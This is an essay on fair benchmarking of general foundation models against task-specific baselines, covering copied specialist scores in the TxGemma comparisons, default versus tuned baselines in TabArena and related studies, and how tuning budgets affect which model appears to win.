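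The review doesn't report whether these errors favoured the new method. The scoring procedure favours neither side, but authors' behaviour might favour the new method, because a team has more reason to look for a mismatch when its model trails an old score than when it leads. Nobody seems to have counted the errors that remain, but I would be surprised if they were evenly balanced.

A shared scoring program solves most of the problem of comparing copied scores with new ones. Machine translation has SacreBLEU, which prints a signature of its settings so that readers can check that two scores were computed the same way. Without such a tool, authors can at least keep scores on different metrics apart. For example, Xu and colleagues left the general model GENA-LM out of the main table in their genomics comparison because its published results used other metrics.

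### Another rule for the final model, and an older recipe

A neural network changes throughout its training, so researchers have to choose which version to test. They should use validation scores to choose, as they do for hyperparameters, but some use the test scores and so report results that are too high.

Adamczyk and Czech cite earlier work that traced failed replications of graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as a network of atoms, to this lack of separation between choosing a model and testing it. Under strict rules, simple baselines that ignored how the atoms were connected could beat some of these networks. A copied score with this flaw favours the task-specific model, so a general model tested under the strict rules looks worse than it should. The best published score for a task is also biased upward because it is the maximum of many noisy results.

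Once the settings are fixed, some teams add the validation examples to the training set and train again, while others leave them out. With 1,500 training molecules and 500 validation molecules, adding them gives the model a third more labelled data, which favours whichever side does it.

Copying scores obtained with old training recipes favours the general model. A 2017 score reflects that year's optimisation methods, software and computing budget, and the same task-specific model might score higher if it were trained today. DNABERT-2's architecture, trained from scratch, scored three points higher on H3 in 2026 than in 2023, which fits this pattern, although one dataset can't show that a newer recipe was the cause.

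### TxGemma's 66 comparisons

The TxGemma paper has a large table in which nearly all of these problems could arise. Wang and colleagues took Gemma-2, a general language model with 27 billion weights, and trained it further on about seven million examples from the Therapeutics Data Commons. The resulting model takes molecules, proteins and disease names as text. It uses one set of weights for 66 tasks, from predicting whether a molecule is toxic to predicting whether a clinical trial will succeed. The main result is that TxGemma beats the best specialist model on 26 tasks and beats or nearly matches it on 50.

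Wang and colleagues copied every specialist score from the Commons' leaderboards or, for tasks without a leaderboard, from a literature review. The values agree with those in *Tx-LLM* (Zambrano Chaves, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TxGemma's predecessor. That earlier model beat the specialists on 22 tasks and beat or nearly matched them on 43.

The paper defines "near" as within 10%. Going through its detailed results task by task gives this count:

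| TxGemma compared with the copied specialist score | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Better | 22 |
| Equal to three decimals | 1 |
| Worse, but within 10% | 19 |
| Worse by more than 10% | 21 |
| No specialist score found | 3 |

The 26 reported wins equal the 22 real wins plus the tie and the three tasks without a rival. Tx-LLM's wins seem to have been counted the same way, since its ten reported wins on tasks with a numerical answer include the same three tasks.

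The reported 50 is harder to reproduce. A 10% band gives 42 of the 63 tasks that have a specialist score, or 45 if the three tasks without one are counted too. A fixed band of 0.1 on every metric gives 50, again counting those three, so Wang and colleagues may have used that, although the same rule gives 45 for the predecessor instead of the reported 43. A fixed band allows a larger percentage gap where scores are low. On predicting how long a drug stays in the body, TxGemma's correlation with the true values is 0.458 and the specialist's is 0.547. The gap is less than 0.1, but TxGemma's score is 16% lower.

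The works cited for the specialist scores date from 2009 to 2024. For leaderboard tasks, the year is when the method was published, and the score may be newer. The scores taken from the literature are a bigger concern. Thirteen of them come from papers published before the Therapeutics Data Commons appeared in 2021, so those teams cannot have tested on the splits it generates. One is a 2009 accuracy of 0.770 for predicting whether a substance causes cancer in rodents. TxGemma's accuracy is 0.857 on a test set of 56 molecules, or 48 correct answers. An accuracy of 0.770 on the same set would be about 43 correct answers, so TxGemma leads by about five molecules, and the 2009 team almost certainly tested on different ones.

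The age of the scores doesn't explain TxGemma's overall record, though, because TxGemma beats only five of those thirteen old scores and loses to the other eight. Some of the old papers may have used random splits, which would have made their scores too high for this comparison.

Another way to check for outdated specialist scores is to compare them with those of MolE, a general model for small molecules whose published results also appear in the TxGemma paper. MolE beats the "best" specialist score on seven of 22 shared tasks. Replacing the specialist scores with MolE's on those seven tasks would turn only one of TxGemma's wins into a loss, 0.690 to 0.692.

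By my count, 28 of the 63 specialist scores are for leaderboard tasks and 35 are for tasks from the literature review. TxGemma beats the specialist score on seven of the leaderboard tasks (25%) and 15 of the literature tasks (43%). The literature scores may be easier to beat, but the gap could also be due to chance or to differences between the tasks. For example, several literature tasks include disease or cell-line names, which a language model may know something about from its pre-training.

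The specialist scores have no error bars. For TxGemma, Wang and colleagues give 95% intervals on the 22 tasks it shares with MolE, all of which concern toxicity or what the body does with a drug. They compare these intervals with MolE's scores but not with the specialists'. In that second comparison, the specialist's score lies inside TxGemma's interval on 11 tasks and is better than every value in the interval on the other 11. TxGemma's three wins and one tie against the specialists are all on tasks where the specialist's score lies inside the interval.

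The task on P-glycoprotein, a protein that pumps drugs out of cells, is typical. The metric is AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. TxGemma scores 0.936 and the specialist 0.935, but TxGemma's interval runs from 0.904 to 0.964. If both models had been scored on the same molecules, a paired test might still detect a small difference, but that test would require the specialist's individual predictions.

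Even TxGemma's own numbers are not entirely consistent. Its error on solubility is 0.821 in the comparison with specialists and 0.907 in the comparison with MolE. Only the lower figure is within 10% of the specialist's error of 0.761.

For each test case, TxGemma's prompt contained the ten most similar labelled examples from the training and validation sets combined. On the blood-brain dataset, this added 203 validation molecules to the 1,421 training molecules, a seventh more. TxGemma therefore had more labels to draw on than a specialist model trained only on the training set, with the validation set kept for choosing settings. This advantage is probably small, because Zambrano Chaves and colleagues found no significant difference in performance when they varied the number of prompt examples from none to ten with a smaller version of Tx-LLM.

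On the task of predicting from an antibody's sequence whether it is suitable for development as a drug, the specialist score copied from an earlier paper is 0.510. TxGemma scores 0.767, one of its largest leads over a specialist, but Gemma-2 scores 0.701 before any training on drug data. Either the specialist's score comes from a different test set or nobody had published a strong specialist for this task. Either way, TxGemma's lead is weak evidence about how it compares with specialists.

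The other suspicious row may be unfair to TxGemma. The Commons has five measures of how two drugs act together on cancer cells, and the specialist scores for these are all credited to the same work. TxGemma has a lower error on four. On the fifth, the Loewe score, its error is 17.3, nearly twice the specialist's 9.2. All three sizes of TxGemma and both sizes of Tx-LLM have errors between 17.3 and 18.7 on this measure. These models may really be weaker here, or their data may have been prepared differently from the specialist's.

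Four of the copied "specialist" scores, all on enzymes that break down drugs, come from the method in *Strategies for Pre-training Graph Neural Networks*, which is itself pre-trained and so not a true specialist. TxGemma loses all four comparisons, so its record might have been better against only true specialists.

TxGemma, using a single set of weights, beats the published score or comes within 10% of it on two-thirds of the tasks that have one. That is useful to a chemist who wants quick estimates of many properties. But the comparison does not show that TxGemma is more accurate than the best specialist on 26 tasks, and even the 22 real wins would need to be confirmed by re-running the models on the same splits.

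### The case for copying

Re-running all the specialist models would have been a huge job. Their 63 scores come from about 40 works, each with its own software and data format, and some may have no usable code. A team that had to re-run them all would probably test on far fewer tasks, and readers would know less about how the general model does across the field.

Another reason to copy scores is that a method's inventors know how to tune it and want it to look good. A rival team lacks that experience and motive, so a re-run score can be too low even if the test set, metric and code all match. This may have happened when the DNABERT-2 team ran HyenaDNA.

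Xu and colleagues assume that the creators of general models try to show their own method at its best, even if they don't always tune it fully. For genomics, Xu and colleagues ran only the supervised models themselves and took the general models' scores from the paper that introduced the Nucleotide Transformer. If those scores show the general models at their best, copying them makes the comparison harder for DASHA, the automated specialist, and makes its higher average more convincing.

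The assumption that a copied score reflects careful tuning is safest for the Nucleotide Transformer, because its inventors measured the score and had an incentive to tune the model well. The scores for HyenaDNA, DNABERT-2 and the other general models came from the same paper, so the researchers who measured them were promoting a competing model and lacked that incentive.

Xu and colleagues could not simply copy published scores for their comparison of models on satellite images, because it included GeoBench, a newer set of tasks on which many of the general models had no published results. They therefore fine-tuned 11 pre-trained models themselves, following the procedure that each model's authors recommended and adding some automated tuning. As a check, they also ran the models on older benchmarks that had published scores. Their own scores were systematically lower than the published ones,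 despite the extra tuning.

Xu and colleagues may have scored lower because they missed details that the original teams knew about, in which case their re-runs understate how well the general models perform. Or the original teams may have reported favourable runs or chosen their final models on the test data, in which case the lower scores are more accurate. Without the original runs, nobody can tell how much each explanation contributes.

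On the satellite tasks, the best general model, DOFA-Large, averages 78.80 and DASHA averages 77.85. Xu and colleagues conclude that the specialist is competitive because it comes within one point without any pre-training. If their re-runs understate the general models' performance, the true gap is wider, so this conclusion is less secure than the one for genomics, where any bias in the Nucleotide Transformer's own scores probably disadvantages DASHA.

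Copying the published satellite scores would not have solved the problem, because DASHA would have been compared with numbers that Xu and colleagues could not reproduce, and only on the older tasks. Nobody would have known about the shortfall. Running a rival first on a benchmark where it already has a published score takes little work, since it needs one extra dataset and no new code. If the new score matches the published one, readers can place more trust in the re-runs on new datasets. If it doesn't, they know which model the error is likely to favour.

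## What does a baseline run at default settings show?

A default run shows how well a method predicts before anyone tunes its settings to the dataset. Tuning improves some methods only slightly and others a great deal. A general model's lead over a default run therefore means little unless the reader knows which method was run and how good its defaults are.

### Where defaults come from

Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, describe the way software packages set their default values as often "ad hoc or heuristic".

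XGBoost uses gradient boosting, building decision trees one after another so that each corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones. Probst and colleagues list its defaults as 500 trees and a learning rate of 0.3, so each tree's correction is scaled to 30% of its full size. The single setting they found with the lowest average error over 38 datasets was 4,168 trees and a learning rate of 0.018. For nearest neighbours, a method that predicts from the most similar training examples, the default was 7 neighbours and the best value was 30, the highest their search allowed. In one forecasting package, the default gives the model only about the last five time steps as input.

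General models have defaults too, and these can be just as accidental. TabDPT, a tabular foundation model, predicts each new row from a limited number of labelled rows retrieved from the table. Its paper gives that number as 1,024, but its code defaults to 128. Erickson and colleagues chose 1,024 for TabArena because 128 performed poorly in preliminary experiments. A team that ran the code with its default settings would have reported weaker results and could have accurately described them as a default run.

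### How much tuning adds

Probst and colleagues call the gain from tuning a method its tunability. On dataset j it is

tunability on j = error(default, j) − error(best setting for j, j)

and the method's overall tunability is the average over datasets. The default in this formula can be the one in the package. It can also be a learned default, the single setting that does best on average over many datasets.

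The team collected about 2.5 million runs at random settings and trained a model for each dataset to predict the score from the settings. They then searched each model's predictions for 100,000 random settings to find the best one, because a brute-force search on every dataset would take too long. The table gives the results as differences in AUROC.

| Method | Gain from tuning over the package default | Part that a learned default already provides | Part left for tuning |
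|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net (a linear model) | 0.069 | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| Support vector machine | 0.056 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| XGBoost | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Single decision tree | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Random forest | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

A random forest, which averages many separately trained trees, loses only 0.010 at default settings, while XGBoost loses 0.043. A table of default runs can therefore rank the forest above XGBoost on datasets where XGBoost is better. *To tune or not to tune?* (2021), which tried 500 settings on each of 200 datasets, also found random forests among the least tunable methods and gradient boosting among the most.

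These gains are close to the most that tuning could bring, because a real search tries far fewer than 100,000 settings and has to choose among them using noisy validation scores. They are also averages, and tuning matters much more on a few datasets. For the elastic net, the gain on one dataset was 0.5, the difference between guessing and perfect ranking.

### Defaults learned from many datasets

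Without any tuning by the user, a better default would provide more than half of the benefit of tuning for XGBoost, but only a seventh for the support vector machine, whose best settings differ too much between datasets.

The table's figures for learned defaults come from datasets that weren't used to choose those defaults. The elastic net's learned default beats the package's by 0.023 in accuracy on the 38 datasets used to choose it, but by only 0.001 on held-out datasets. A new model's default results can be inflated in the same way. If researchers adjust its "default" settings while watching its benchmark scores and then report those scores, the default run has been tuned on the test data.

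In *Better by Default*, Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024) learned default settings on 118 datasets and tested them on 90 others. They did this for three gradient-boosting programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and their own neural network, RealMLP. They tested each method with up to three kinds of settings: the library's defaults, the learned defaults, and the best of 50 random settings for each dataset.

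The tree programs' learned defaults did about as well as the 50-setting search on the first group of datasets. On the new datasets, they did worse than the search but still much better than the library defaults. RealMLP's defaults transferred better, as their gap to the tuned version was not much larger on the new datasets than on the first group.

Even when defaults are learned, there are several to choose from. On the new classification datasets, XGBoost did better with the defaults Probst and colleagues had published years earlier than with those Holzmüller and colleagues had just learned. Holzmüller's team suggests that the older defaults may come from datasets more similar to the new ones, or may benefit from using more and deeper trees.

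A general model is in some ways an extreme case of a learned default. Holzmüller and colleagues learned only a handful of settings, and they point out that TabPFN's developers learned an entire prediction method from artificial datasets. So when a paper runs TabPFN and XGBoost "at defaults", TabPFN's default is the result of a long computation over a huge number of datasets, while an XGBoost default may be a number that a programmer chose by hand.

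### How TabArena tests a model

The best evidence on what default runs conceal comes from TabArena, because it gives most models three separate ratings. Erickson and colleagues started with 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and checked them by hand. They kept 51, each with between 500 and 250,000 training rows. The 16 models at the launch in 2025 were six tree-based methods, five neural networks, two simple baselines and three tabular foundation models (TabPFNv2, TabICL and TabDPT). The procedure for a tunable model has five steps:

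1. The team splits each dataset into training and test parts several times, 30 times if it has fewer than 2,500 rows and nine times otherwise.
2. On each split, they run the model at its default setting and at 200 settings drawn at random from its search space, the set of values that tuning may try.
3. For each setting, they cut the training part into eight folds and train eight copies of the model, each on seven folds. Each copy's predictions on its missing fold supply the validation score. On the test part, the team averages the eight copies' predictions.
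4. The default rating uses the default setting, and the tuned rating uses the setting with the best validation score.
5. For the third rating, they build a post-hoc ensemble, a weighted average of the predictions from several settings. The usual way to do this is to add settings to the average one at a time, always taking the one that most improves its validation score. A setting may enter more than once, which gives it more weight.

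The general models get slightly different treatment. TabICL and TabDPT run only at their defaults because their creators specify no tuning. All three general models receive all the training data as labelled examples, without the eight-fold averaging, on the advice of the developers of TabPFN and TabICL. The full exercise involved training about 25 million models and took about 15 years of computing time.

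Even the default rating in this procedure is favourable to task-specific models. It averages eight copies of the model, and the gradient-boosting programs may build up to 10,000 trees, stopping when the validation score no longer improves. A researcher who calls LightGBM once with no arguments gets neither benefit and would probably see a lower score.

### What happened to the order

These are the launch ratings in Elo points, in order of the default rating. Most of the 95% intervals extend 20 to 35 points either way.

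| Model | Kind | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | trees | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
| TabICL | general model | 1388 | – | – |
| TabM | neural network | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 |
| TabPFNv2 | general model | 1317 | 1346 | 1414 |
| ModernNCA | neural network | 1302 | 1404 | 1435 |
| TabDPT | general model | 1298 | – | – |
| RealMLP | neural network | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |
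| XGBoost | trees | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 |
| LightGBM | trees | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| EBM | trees | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 |
| TorchMLP | neural network | 1067 | 1223 | 1334 |
| FastaiMLP | neural network | 1009 | 1159 | 1250 |
| Random forest | trees | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 |
| Extra Trees | trees | 970 | 1198 | 1242 |
| Linear model | simple baseline | 856 | 882 | 919 |
| Nearest neighbours | simple baseline | 456 | 607 | 684 |

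LightGBM ranks ninth at default settings, behind all three general models, but tuning moves it up to third, ahead of all of them. TabDPT, which ran on every dataset, leads default LightGBM by 92 Elo points, so by the Elo formula it should win on about 63% of datasets. With the same TabDPT predictions, the expected win rate drops to 29% against tuned LightGBM and 21% against the tuned and ensembled version.

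Tuning barely changes CatBoost's rating. With default settings, CatBoost rates higher than XGBoost does after a search of 200 random settings, even though that search took about 100 times as long. A paper that uses default CatBoost as its baseline therefore understates the performance of task-specific models far less than one that uses default LightGBM, yet both could describe their baseline as "gradient-boosted trees with default settings".

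RealMLP's rise to first place depends on ensembling, and its lead over TabM is within the margin of error. Tuning adds 103 points and ensembling another 220, more than for any other model. If Erickson and colleagues had stopped at tuning, as most earlier benchmarks did, CatBoost would have been first and RealMLP would have stayed seventh. The team discloses that it includes creators of RealMLP, TabICL and TabPFNv2. The neural networks' creators supplied or agreed to the search spaces for their models, while the team chose most of the search spaces for the tree methods through its own experiments.

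The ratings of TabPFNv2 and TabICL are lowered because the table gives them the default random forest's score on datasets they couldn't handle. TabPFNv2 could handle only 33 of the 51 datasets, those with at most 10,000 training rows, 500 columns and 10 classes. TabICL could handle only 36, all of them classification tasks. At launch, on the 33 small datasets that suited it, TabPFNv2 beat the other individual models by a large margin, even when the task-specific ones were tuned and ensembled. Newer general models such as TabPFN-3.5 have since relaxed the size limits.

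Elo also makes the changes in error look bigger than they are. Tuning and ensembling raised LightGBM by 326 Elo points, but its error fell only modestly. On average, the best entry on a dataset had an error 13.3% below default LightGBM's and 8.3% below that of the tuned and ensembled version.

TabDPT's median training time was 22.5 seconds per 1,000 rows on a graphics processor. LightGBM needed about two seconds per setting on an ordinary processor, so it could have tried about ten settings in the same time. Its rating after ten settings is probably between 1206 and 1450, so neither end of the table is quite the right comparison for the effort claim.

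### Forty-one points on three audio datasets

TabArena changes a method's settings but not the method itself. In many papers, a stronger baseline differs in both method and settings. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (Lafrance, 2026) is an unusually well-documented example because it reports its results from before the baseline was improved.

Lafrance wanted to know whether one classification method could serve every kind of data once another program had turned each image, recording or molecule into a list of numbers. In the first of the method's three stages, a small network trained from scratch on each dataset moves each class's examples towards a separate point, with the points spaced as far apart as possible. The method skips this stage if the list has 30 numbers or fewer. Next, TabICL predicts the class from labelled examples. The last stage rescales the probabilities,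 without changing the predicted class, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

The test covered 95 datasets. Thirty-five spanned seven kinds of data: images, general audio, speech, text, molecules, time series and tables. The other 60 were all tables, and Lafrance describes them as a subset of TabArena. That description is puzzling because TabArena launched with 51 datasets, and at least two of the datasets Lafrance names are not among them. Each dataset in the group of 35 pairs a source with a way of turning it into numbers, so the nine audio and speech datasets come from only three collections of recordings.

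Lafrance argues that the claim "method X transfers to images" can refer to four different comparisons, and keeps them apart:

- The main comparison gives the pipeline and its rivals the same lists of numbers, and the pipeline has to beat the strongest tuned lightweight baseline. This is a linear model tuned over 30 trials or XGBoost tuned over 50, with a random forest and LightGBM at default settings as further candidates.
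- The "oracle" result picks the best of the pipeline's four variants by looking at the test data. The variants use either the original or the transformed numbers, with either TabICL or logistic regression as the classifier.
- The "deployed" result picks the variant on validation data, as a user would have to.
- The last comparison is with specialised networks trained in full on the task, such as an audio network for sound recordings. Lafrance says that these usually win on quality but take much longer to train.

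The oracle version won or came within one percentage point on 94.3% of the 35 datasets, while the deployed version did so on 77.1%. On 59 of the 60 tables (one lacked a complete baseline), the figures were 96.6% and 91.5%. Most of these successes were ties. For comparison, logistic regression on the original numbers, with no general model, won or tied on 51.4% of the 35 datasets.

In an earlier version of the study, the baseline was an untuned linear model, and three audio datasets showed gains averaging about 41 percentage points. Lafrance took them for a separate group that the pipeline had "rescued". The paper says that this group "disappears entirely" once tuned XGBoost joins the baselines, but the figures in its appendix show a large reduction, with gains averaging about 15 points still left:

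| Audio collection and features | Gain over the untuned linear model | Gain over the strongest tuned baseline | Strongest tuned baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanSound8K, 40 spectral features | about 46 | 7.3 | XGBoost |
| ESC-50, 40 spectral features | about 41 | 18.7 | XGBoost |
| ESC-50, 512 spectral statistics | about 36 | 18.0 | linear model |

In the first two rows, the baseline changed from a linear model to a set of trees as well as from untuned to tuned, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to tuning alone. On ESC-50 with 40 features, the untuned linear model scored about 0.23 and tuned XGBoost about 0.45. Separating the two causes would require two missing runs, a tuned linear model and XGBoost at default settings. If default XGBoost scored 0.43, nearly all of the change would be due to the type of model, whereas a score of 0.25 would mean nearly all of it was due to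 tuning.

The third row comes closer to isolating the effect of tuning, because the strongest baseline there is still a linear model. The gain in that row fell by half, from about 36 points to 18. With 512 features and only 1,600 training recordings, a linear model can easily fit noise, so the strength of the penalty on large weights matters a lot. With 40 features there is less noise to fit, and a linear model can't draw a curved boundary between classes, whatever the penalty. The change of model type therefore probably explains more of the difference in the first two rows, but we can't confirm that from the published runs.

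The remaining gains may also be somewhat too high. The paper reports a gain of 9.6 points on a speech dataset, but the deployed pipeline lost on both speech datasets. The listed gains therefore seem to come from the variant that did best on the test data.

Even in Lafrance's stricter comparison, a random forest or LightGBM at default settings beat XGBoost after 50 tuning trials on two of the 35 datasets. Tuning one method therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger baseline than running another at its defaults.

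### The case for default runs

*Learning Multiple Defaults for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) notes that users often neglect to tune their models' settings, and suggests this may be because tuning adds running time, complicates the code and requires a search they are unsure how to set up. *Systematic Literature Review on Application of Learning-based Approaches in Continuous Integration* (2024) covers 52 studies that apply machine learning to the automatic building and testing of software. Ten of them used the library's defaults, four took settings from the literature, and 14 did not report how they chose their settings. If some researchers use the defaults in published work, a hospital analyst with only an afternoon for the task probably does too. For such a user, the right comparison is between a general model at its defaults and XGBoost at its defaults.

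Default runs also take little compute, so a team can test more datasets, and they leave the team less room to favour its own model by tuning it harder. In *Random forest versus logistic regression*, Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix (2018) deliberately used default settings for the random forest and compared it with logistic regression on 243 datasets. The forest was more accurate on about 69% of them, and its AUROC was 0.041 higher on average (95% interval 0.031 to 0.053).

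A comparison at default settings is good evidence of which method works better as people commonly use it, but weaker evidence about the methods themselves. Probst and colleagues list zero as the default penalty for an elastic net, which makes it ordinary logistic regression. They estimate that tuning the penalty and its form adds 0.069, while tuning a random forest adds 0.010. Taken at face value, the difference between these gains would more than cancel the forest's lead at default settings, although the two studies used different collections of datasets and the estimates assume a nearly perfect search.

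A comparison of defaults is fair only if both sides use defaults. Schelter, He and colleagues (2019), in *FairPrep*, inspected the code of an earlier study of methods that reduce unfairness in classifiers and found that it tuned those methods but left the ordinary classifiers at their defaults. Their experiments suggest that missing tuning often caused the very unstable results in such studies, so a default baseline can make a comparison noisier as well as making the baseline easier to beat.

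The defaults also have to suit the metric. Holzmüller and colleagues trained RealMLP with label smoothing, which teaches the network to be slightly less certain of every label. Label smoothing helps accuracy but can hurt AUROC. TabArena doesn't score by accuracy, so its default settings for RealMLP leave it out.

A user who avoids tuning can still choose among several programs. Holzmüller and colleagues ran RealMLP and the three gradient-boosting programs at their learned defaults and kept whichever did best on validation data. This was faster on average than trying 50 settings of a single method, and about as accurate as the best of those searches. A paper that claims its general model is the best choice without tuning should therefore compare it with the best of several default runs, chosen on validation data.

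### What a win over a default run leaves open

Beating a task-specific model run at default settings doesn't settle whether the general model is more accurate, and it is weak evidence about whether neural networks are better than trees. *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) cites earlier work by Lavesson and Davidsson, which found that tuning often matters more than the choice of algorithm. Where that holds, a difference between two untuned methods may reflect their settings more than their designs.

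A general model's loss to a specialist at default settings is more informative than a win, because tuning the specialist would normally widen the gap. The loss is therefore enough to reject the claim that the general model is more accurate, unless that model also had room to improve. This caveat applies to Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim's time-series results, because they kept the general models frozen.

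When the general model wins, readers can compare its lead with the usual gain from tuning the baseline. Suppose it leads by 0.02 in AUROC on a collection of two-class tables. If the baseline is a default random forest, the lead is twice the average tuning gain of 0.010 that Probst and colleagues estimated, and some of it would probably remain after tuning. If the baseline is default XGBoost, the lead is less than half the average gain of 0.043, and tuned XGBoost would more likely than not come out ahead. The XGBoost comparison therefore needs a tuned run more, although the estimates are rough because they come from 38 datasets and the defaults of 2018.

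## How much tuning does a baseline need, and when are two tuning efforts equal?

A baseline has had enough tuning when further trials would no longer change which model wins. The number of trials needed depends on the gap between the models, the settings the search may try, and how reliable the validation scores are. Benchmarks set different limits. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 94 biomedical datasets, lists limits from 20 settings per model in MoleculeNet to about 400 in a 2022 comparison of trees with neural networks. *TabBioMed* itself allows 100, and TabArena allows 200.

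### The best of n trials

Dodge, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, derived how a model's best validation score should rise with the number of settings tried. They assume random search, in which each trial draws its setting independently from the search space. Let F(v) be the chance that a single trial scores v or less. The best of n trials is v or less only if all n of them are, so

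chance that the best of n is at most v = F(v)^n

Suppose a specialist's scores are spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.80. Then F(v) = (v − 0.70)/0.10, and averaging over the distribution of the best score gives

expected best of n = 0.80 − 0.10/(n + 1)

Now suppose a general model scores 0.785 on the same dataset, and that test scores match validation scores.

| Trials | Specialist's expected best score | Chance that the specialist beats 0.785 |
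|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 15% |
| 4 | 0.780 | 48% |
| 9 | 0.790 | 77% |
| 20 | 0.795 | 96% |
| 200 | 0.7995 | over 99.9% |

On average, the general model beats a specialist tuned for four trials and loses to one tuned for nine. Luck matters a great deal at these small budgets. After four trials the specialist still wins almost half the time, so two careful teams with the same budget could easily publish opposite results.

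A team that has run B trials can estimate this whole curve from its logs, without more training. It averages the best scores from every possible group of n trials out of the B. Dodge and colleagues used a slightly different formula, which allows the same trial to enter a group more than once. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this makes the estimate too low. With three scores of 0.70, 0.74 and 0.80, for example, the expected best of two is 0.780 by the first method and 0.769 by the second.

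This error can change which model appears better. In a simulation with 25 trials per model, Tang and colleagues found that the original formula ranked the worse of two text classifiers higher for budgets of 20 to 25. Bootstrap confidence intervals were also unreliable. With 50 trials, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by a budget of n = 20. The curve is therefore most reliable for budgets well below the number of trials run.

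The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many trials are enough. The chance that at least one of n random settings is among the best 5% in the search space is 1 − 0.95^n. This chance is 64% with 20 trials and reaches 95% with 59. A 95% chance of finding a setting in the best 1% takes 299 trials. In the example above, any top-5% setting scores at least 0.795, so a few dozen trials would be plenty. A method that works well only in a small part of its search space needs many more.

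### Comparisons that the budget decided

Dodge and colleagues trained logistic regression on word counts and a convolutional network to sort sentences into five grades of sentiment, trying 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the convolutional network did for larger budgets. The best validation accuracies were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network.

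Measuring the tuning budget in time instead of trials helps logistic regression. One of its trials took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, while a network trial took 39 seconds on a graphics card, so all 50 logistic regression trials took about as long as two network trials. The network needed 16 trials, or over ten minutes, to reach an expected accuracy of 39.5%, and logistic regression would probably still have been ahead at that point.

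In another experiment, they gave one sentiment classifier three kinds of input: GloVe, a fixed list of numbers for each word; ELMo, a pre-trained language model, with frozen weights; and ELMo with fine-tuning. GloVe did best with less than two hours for tuning, frozen ELMo did best between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuned ELMo did best with ten days. Tang and colleagues compared GloVe and ELMo on the same dataset with a different classifier, but they measured the budget in trials instead of time, and ELMo was ahead at every budget. Two papers could therefore disagree about whether a pre-trained model wins at a small tuning budget and both be right, if one measures the budget in trials and the other in hours.

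Dodge and colleagues also used the curve to estimate how much tuning lay behind published results. The paper that introduced SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared a new model, DGEM, with three baselines. To match the published accuracies, a simple word-overlap baseline needed about two random trials and DGEM needed about 20. With more trials, every model did substantially better than its published score, and which model did best depended on the number of trials. The SciTail paper didn't describe its tuning, so these estimates depend on the search spaces Dodge and colleagues chose. Still, they are consistent with the common suspicion that researchers tune their own model more than the baselines.

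As with default runs, unequal tuning casts doubt on a result only when the model with more tuning wins, because the tuning may explain the win. Dodge and colleagues give the example of an older language model that another team had tuned with 1,500 rounds of automatic search. A new model with a smaller tuning budget can show that it is better by beating that score, but losing to it doesn't show that the new model is worse.

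### The best published score is a best of n too

Suppose ten specialists are equally good, with a true accuracy of 0.80, and each published result has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the highest of ten results is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best published score would be about 0.815. With 100 methods, it would be about 0.825. A new model as good as the original ten would have a one in eleven chance of beating them all. The top-scoring specialist would itself average 0.80 if it were re-run on fresh data.

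Real cases are usually milder. If one method is much better than the rest, it will normally hold the record on merit. If all ten teams used the same test set, an easy set raises all their scores, so only noise that differs between methods affects which one wins.

This bias works against the general model. For example, Wang and colleagues compared TxGemma with the best score they could find for each task, and some of its narrow losses may be to specialists that scored well by luck. Weak tuning of older specialists favors the general model, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel on any particular task.

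### The search space and the person

How much nine trials achieve depends on the search space. Suppose a second researcher tunes the specialist from the example above, but allows such a wide range of learning rates that half of the settings fail and score below 0.70. The chance of beating the general model's 0.785 after nine trials is then 50%, compared with 77% in the narrower space. A space that is too narrow can be worse, because no number of trials will find good settings that it leaves out. A best value at the edge of its range is a warning sign of this. Probst and colleagues, for example, got a best value of 30 neighbours when 30 was the highest their search allowed.

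The most striking evidence that searching over settings doesn't replace knowledge of a method comes from film recommendations. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, studied MovieLens 10M, a collection of film ratings on which researchers had reported steady progress for five years. The task is to predict held-out ratings, scored by root-mean-square error, so lower is better. The standard baseline was matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each film by a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Rendle and colleagues carefully set it up again.

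| Method | Published error | Error after careful set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, ordinary training | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
| Matrix factorisation, Bayesian training | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| Best newly proposed method (2017) | 0.7634 | not re-run |

The two published errors in the first row belong to essentially the same method under two names, which was already a sign that something was wrong. After careful set-up, the Bayesian version matched the best of the eleven newer methods in the comparison. Adding ideas about ten years old, such as using the time of each rating and the list of films each user had watched, reduced the error to 0.7485. That is 0.015 lower than the error of the best newer method, while the lowest published error had fallen by only 0.018 between 2013 and 2017.

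Many of the published results had small error bars. For example, one paper reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for its Bayesian baseline. These error bars measure only how much a result varies within one set-up.

Rendle and colleagues suspect that researchers' search spaces left out some choices entirely. An experienced user may centre the ratings before training, shuffle them, or start from particular weights, and may think these steps too obvious to mention. Someone who doesn't know the method will leave them out and can then tune the learning rate for weeks without recovering the lost performance.

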